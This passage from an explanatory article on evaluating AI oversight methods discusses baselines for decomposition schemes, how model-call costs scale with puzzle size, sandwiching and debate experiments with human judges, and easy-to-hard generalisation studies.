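| Same model, unaided | Allow as many tokens as the scheme used, for long reasoning or repeated answers and a vote | The extra computation did the work |
| Same model with code tools | Let it write and run programs | The scheme is a slow way to run a standard solver |
| Model trained on true answers | Train the same network on the experimenter's answer key | A failure was due to bad splits, when the network couldn't learn the task anyway |
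| Supplied split against self-found split | Explain elimination to one version and nothing to the other | The experimenter did the hard part |
| Human teams | Give people the same pieces, notes and limits | The split works only because each helper already knows the whole method |

A comparison at equal computation has to count everything the scheme used, including discarded answers, votes and training. A distilled model may need only one call per question, but if training it took a billion calls and the test has 1,000 questions, the scheme used about a million calls per question. The unaided model should also get the best ordinary method available, since a model that has to answer in one word is easy to beat.

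If the model with code tools scores 100%, this problem family can't show that the scheme is useful, though it may still be useful elsewhere. The experimenter can ban code to study how the scheme splits problems, as long as they don't cite the results as evidence that splitting is the best way to solve those problems.

Evans and colleagues point out that learning is generally harder with IDA than with true answers, because the model trains on its own answers, mistakes included. If a model trained on true answers learns the task and one trained with IDA doesn't, the likely causes are wrong answers or poor splits. If both fail, a different network might do better with the same splits.

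Evans and colleagues suggest starting with splits that a program generates before moving on to human ones. Adding intermediate versions would help. On the random-wiring puzzle, the scheme might receive the full elimination procedure, only the hint that the order of presses doesn't matter, or nothing. If it scored 95%, 90% and 50% respectively, it could work out the method from the hint but not on its own. If it scored 95%, 50% and 50%, it could follow the procedure but not work it out from the hint.

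Human teams need a comparison of their own, with individuals who have the same total time, which Ought's relay experiment lacked.

### Measuring how cost grows

The largest instance a scheme can solve depends heavily on how many model calls it is allowed. Suppose one scheme for the random-wiring puzzle needs 2ⁿ calls to solve an instance with n buttons, and another needs n³. With 10⁶ calls, the first can solve instances with up to 19 buttons and the second up to 100. With 10⁷ calls, the limits rise to 23 and 215. Each tenfold increase in calls adds only three or four buttons to the exponential scheme's limit, however many calls it already had, but more than doubles the polynomial scheme's limit.

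A third scheme might have the same growth as the second but take 1,000 times as much work, perhaps because it explains every step at length and checks each one repeatedly.

| Budget in calls | Largest n at a cost of 2ⁿ | Largest n at a cost of n³ | Largest n at a cost of 1,000 × n³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 19 | 100 | 10 |
| 10⁷ | 23 | 215 | 21 |
| 10⁸ | 26 | 464 | 46 |

If an experimenter allows a million calls and reports only the largest size solved, the polynomial scheme that uses many calls ranks last. With 100 million calls, it solves much larger problems than the exponential scheme. An experimenter should therefore report how the number of calls grows with n as well as the largest n solved.

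Distinguishing polynomial from exponential growth takes at least three problem sizes. If a scheme needs 8,000 calls for n = 20 buttons and 64,000 for n = 40, the number of calls might grow as n³, or it might grow eightfold with every 20 buttons added. At n = 80, the scheme would need 512,000 calls if the growth is polynomial and about 4.1 million if it is exponential.

Wang and colleagues report growth this way. They measured how many training steps a model needed to reach 90% accuracy at each proof depth D, and found the number was proportional to D^γ. The exponent γ was 1.05 when the puzzles used only "if–then" rules and 2.60 when they also used "and", "not", "or" and "for all". Doubling the depth therefore takes about twice as much training for the simplest puzzles and about six times as much for the most complicated. If the experiment had stopped at shallow proofs, a table of the deepest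 proofs solved would not have shown this difference.

Utsho and colleagues instead define a collapse threshold, the level of difficulty at which accuracy falls most steeply. The threshold is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but it also changes with the budget, from just above 19 buttons to just above 23 for the exponential scheme in the table.

The experimenter also has to decide what counts as solving problems of a given size. If the standard is 90% and the test has 20 instances, a scheme whose true accuracy is 80% has a 21% chance of passing. With 100 instances, the chance is below 1%. If the scheme makes repeated attempts, the score should be for the single answer it finally gives. When one attempt in four succeeds, a user with a verifier can expect a correct answer after four attempts, but a user without one can't tell which of the four answers to keep.

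### Sandwiching

Some researchers have avoided puzzles and tested AI help on questions closer to everyday work. Ajeya Cotra, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), proposed a design called sandwiching, in which a model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. For example, a model might know more medicine than a layperson but less than a doctor. The test goes like this:

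1. Non-experts use the model to answer questions they couldn't reliably answer alone.
2. They apply an oversight method, such as debate or splitting the question, and decide when they trust the result.
3. Experts, who have had no part in the work so far, judge how good the answers are.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version that used existing answer keys instead of experts. Participants could chat freely with an unreliable model while answering specialised exam questions and questions about a 5,000-word story, with only five minutes for each story question.

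| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model scored higher than either people or the model alone, but they could have done so without any skill at catching the model's mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest that participants may have answered the exam questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. A rough calculation supports this. If people knew 43% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest, they would score 57%, as they did alone. If they instead copied the model whenever they didn't know, and it was right 57% of the time, as it was when asked directly,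 they would score 76%, close to the 75% they actually scored with the model.

That advantage shrinks as models' knowledge comes to cover nearly everything their users know. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions outside their expertise and a model that was right 75% of the time. Showing people the model's arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

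Debate has done somewhat better. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people in five experiments on little-known scientific topics, such as the risks of mirror life. About half the participants started with the wrong general belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%, while hearing from one AI adviser made no significant difference. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, brought accuracy to 65%. Each question had only two possible answers, so even 65% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

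*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) combines sandwiching with decomposition. A user starts with a vague request, such as one for a recipe-sharing website. The model splits the job into a tree of small decisions, and the user picks or ranks options, or replies "don't care" or "don't know". After each answer, the model revises the rest of the tree. The final specification is scored on how many of a real website's requirements it meets.

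The tree's measured advantage depends on what it is compared with. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the tree met 55% of the requirements and an ordinary conversation met 36%, a relative gain of 54%. But Gemini's coding tool met 46% without asking the user anything, and the tree's relative gain over that tool was 19%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tree scored 62% and the coding tool 60%. Most of the experiments used one AI model to play the user and another to do the scoring.

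Sandwiching has no instance size, but the gap in ability between the overseer and the model can play a similar role. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier study of four oversight games, in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. An experiment with one model and one group of people measures success at only one such gap. Sandwiching also stops working where no expert knows the answer, which is where people would most need the scheme.

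### Training on easy items and testing on hard ones

Easy-to-hard generalisation is another way to simulate a lack of supervision. The experimenter trains a model only on easy problems, then tests it on hard ones whose answers are known but hidden from the model. This does not require splitting problems into parts, as iterated amplification does, or training on progressively larger instances, as some self-training does.

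In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty, and people supplied solutions only for levels 1 to 3. They trained one model to write solutions and a second to judge them, since judging may carry over to harder problems better than writing does. With the second model's judgments as rewards, the first model scored 34.0% on a test covering all five levels. The best earlier model, which had trained on every level, scored 33.0%.

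Most of that improvement came from easy problems. The writer's score rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on levels 4 and 5, a gain of about three problems. The judge was more useful for choosing among many finished solutions, and in that role it helped more on the harder problems. An experimenter should always report results on the hard problems separately.

Other results conflict. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that training on easy data gave 70% to 100% of the benefit of training on hard data. For example, if hard data raised a model's score from 40% to 60%, easy data would raise it to between 54% and 60%. But the models might have seen some of the test questions before, and the benefit may shrink when the gap in difficulty is large. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on easier problems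 did not improve on harder ones, while models trained on hard problems could also solve easy ones.

Part of the disagreement is about what "hard" means. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked questions by how thousands of language models had performed on them, and found that these rankings had little relation to human measures of difficulty such as school grade. They then split each of six datasets into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and sometimes made models worse at distant ones.

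Methods trained on easy items can also learn the wrong thing. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for finding out what a model treats as true, including one trained on simple number comparisons. When the test consisted of political statements, most methods detected the speaker's political leaning instead of whether the statement was true. None of the methods reliably handled any of the three difficulties the researchers introduced.

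Puzzle families avoid some of this confusion because the experimenter can define difficulty by n and, where it matters, constrainedness. Easy-to-hard training is also a useful extra comparison for a decomposition scheme. If a model trained on random-wiring puzzles with up to 10 buttons can directly answer questions about 40 buttons, the scheme didn't need to split those questions.

### Do clean puzzles tell us anything about messy questions?

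The main objection to using puzzles to test decomposition is that they have fixed rules and definite answers, which questions about transport policy lack. Cotra left out Go for a similar reason. A program can determine who won a game and so supply a perfect training signal, which means Go doesn't raise the problem of supervising work that nobody can score.

A scheme could solve every puzzle in the table above without doing the kind of task that concerns Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. These tasks have no clear standard of success, and human judgment on them is systematically wrong. One example is deciding how far a laboratory result applies outside the laboratory. Another is combining pieces of evidence that share the same assumptions, which they think existing oversight methods, including debate, don't handle well.

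But researchers can tell whether a scheme was right only if the task has a checkable answer. If people judge a transport plan badly, a persuasive bad plan gets a high score. Bowkis and colleagues accept that nobody can directly measure performance on the tasks they worry about, so researchers have to predict it from tasks they can measure. The objection is therefore a better reason to be careful about what to conclude from puzzles than to stop using them.

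How much carries over is an open question, and the evidence so far comes from training models rather than splitting problems. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), training a model only on puzzles improved its results on hard mathematics and on larger puzzles. Wang and colleagues found gains of up to 10.66 percentage points on mathematics and general reasoning tests. But mathematics also has definite answers, so gains there don't show that training helps on tasks without them. Utsho and colleagues report that gains in one puzzle family did not extend to others. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy planning problems helped with harder ones in the same format, but hardly helped when the same procedures appeared in a different format.

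Experimenters can narrow the gap by adding one messy feature at a time to a problem whose answer they know. Shared evidence is a good feature to add. If five helpers judge which of two routes is shorter, and each is independently right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. If all five rely on the same map, which is wrong 20% of the time, the vote is right only 80% of the time. An experimenter could give some groups of helpers separate maps and others a shared one, then check whether the scheme's confidence in their answers is 94% for the groups with separate maps and 80% for those with a shared one.
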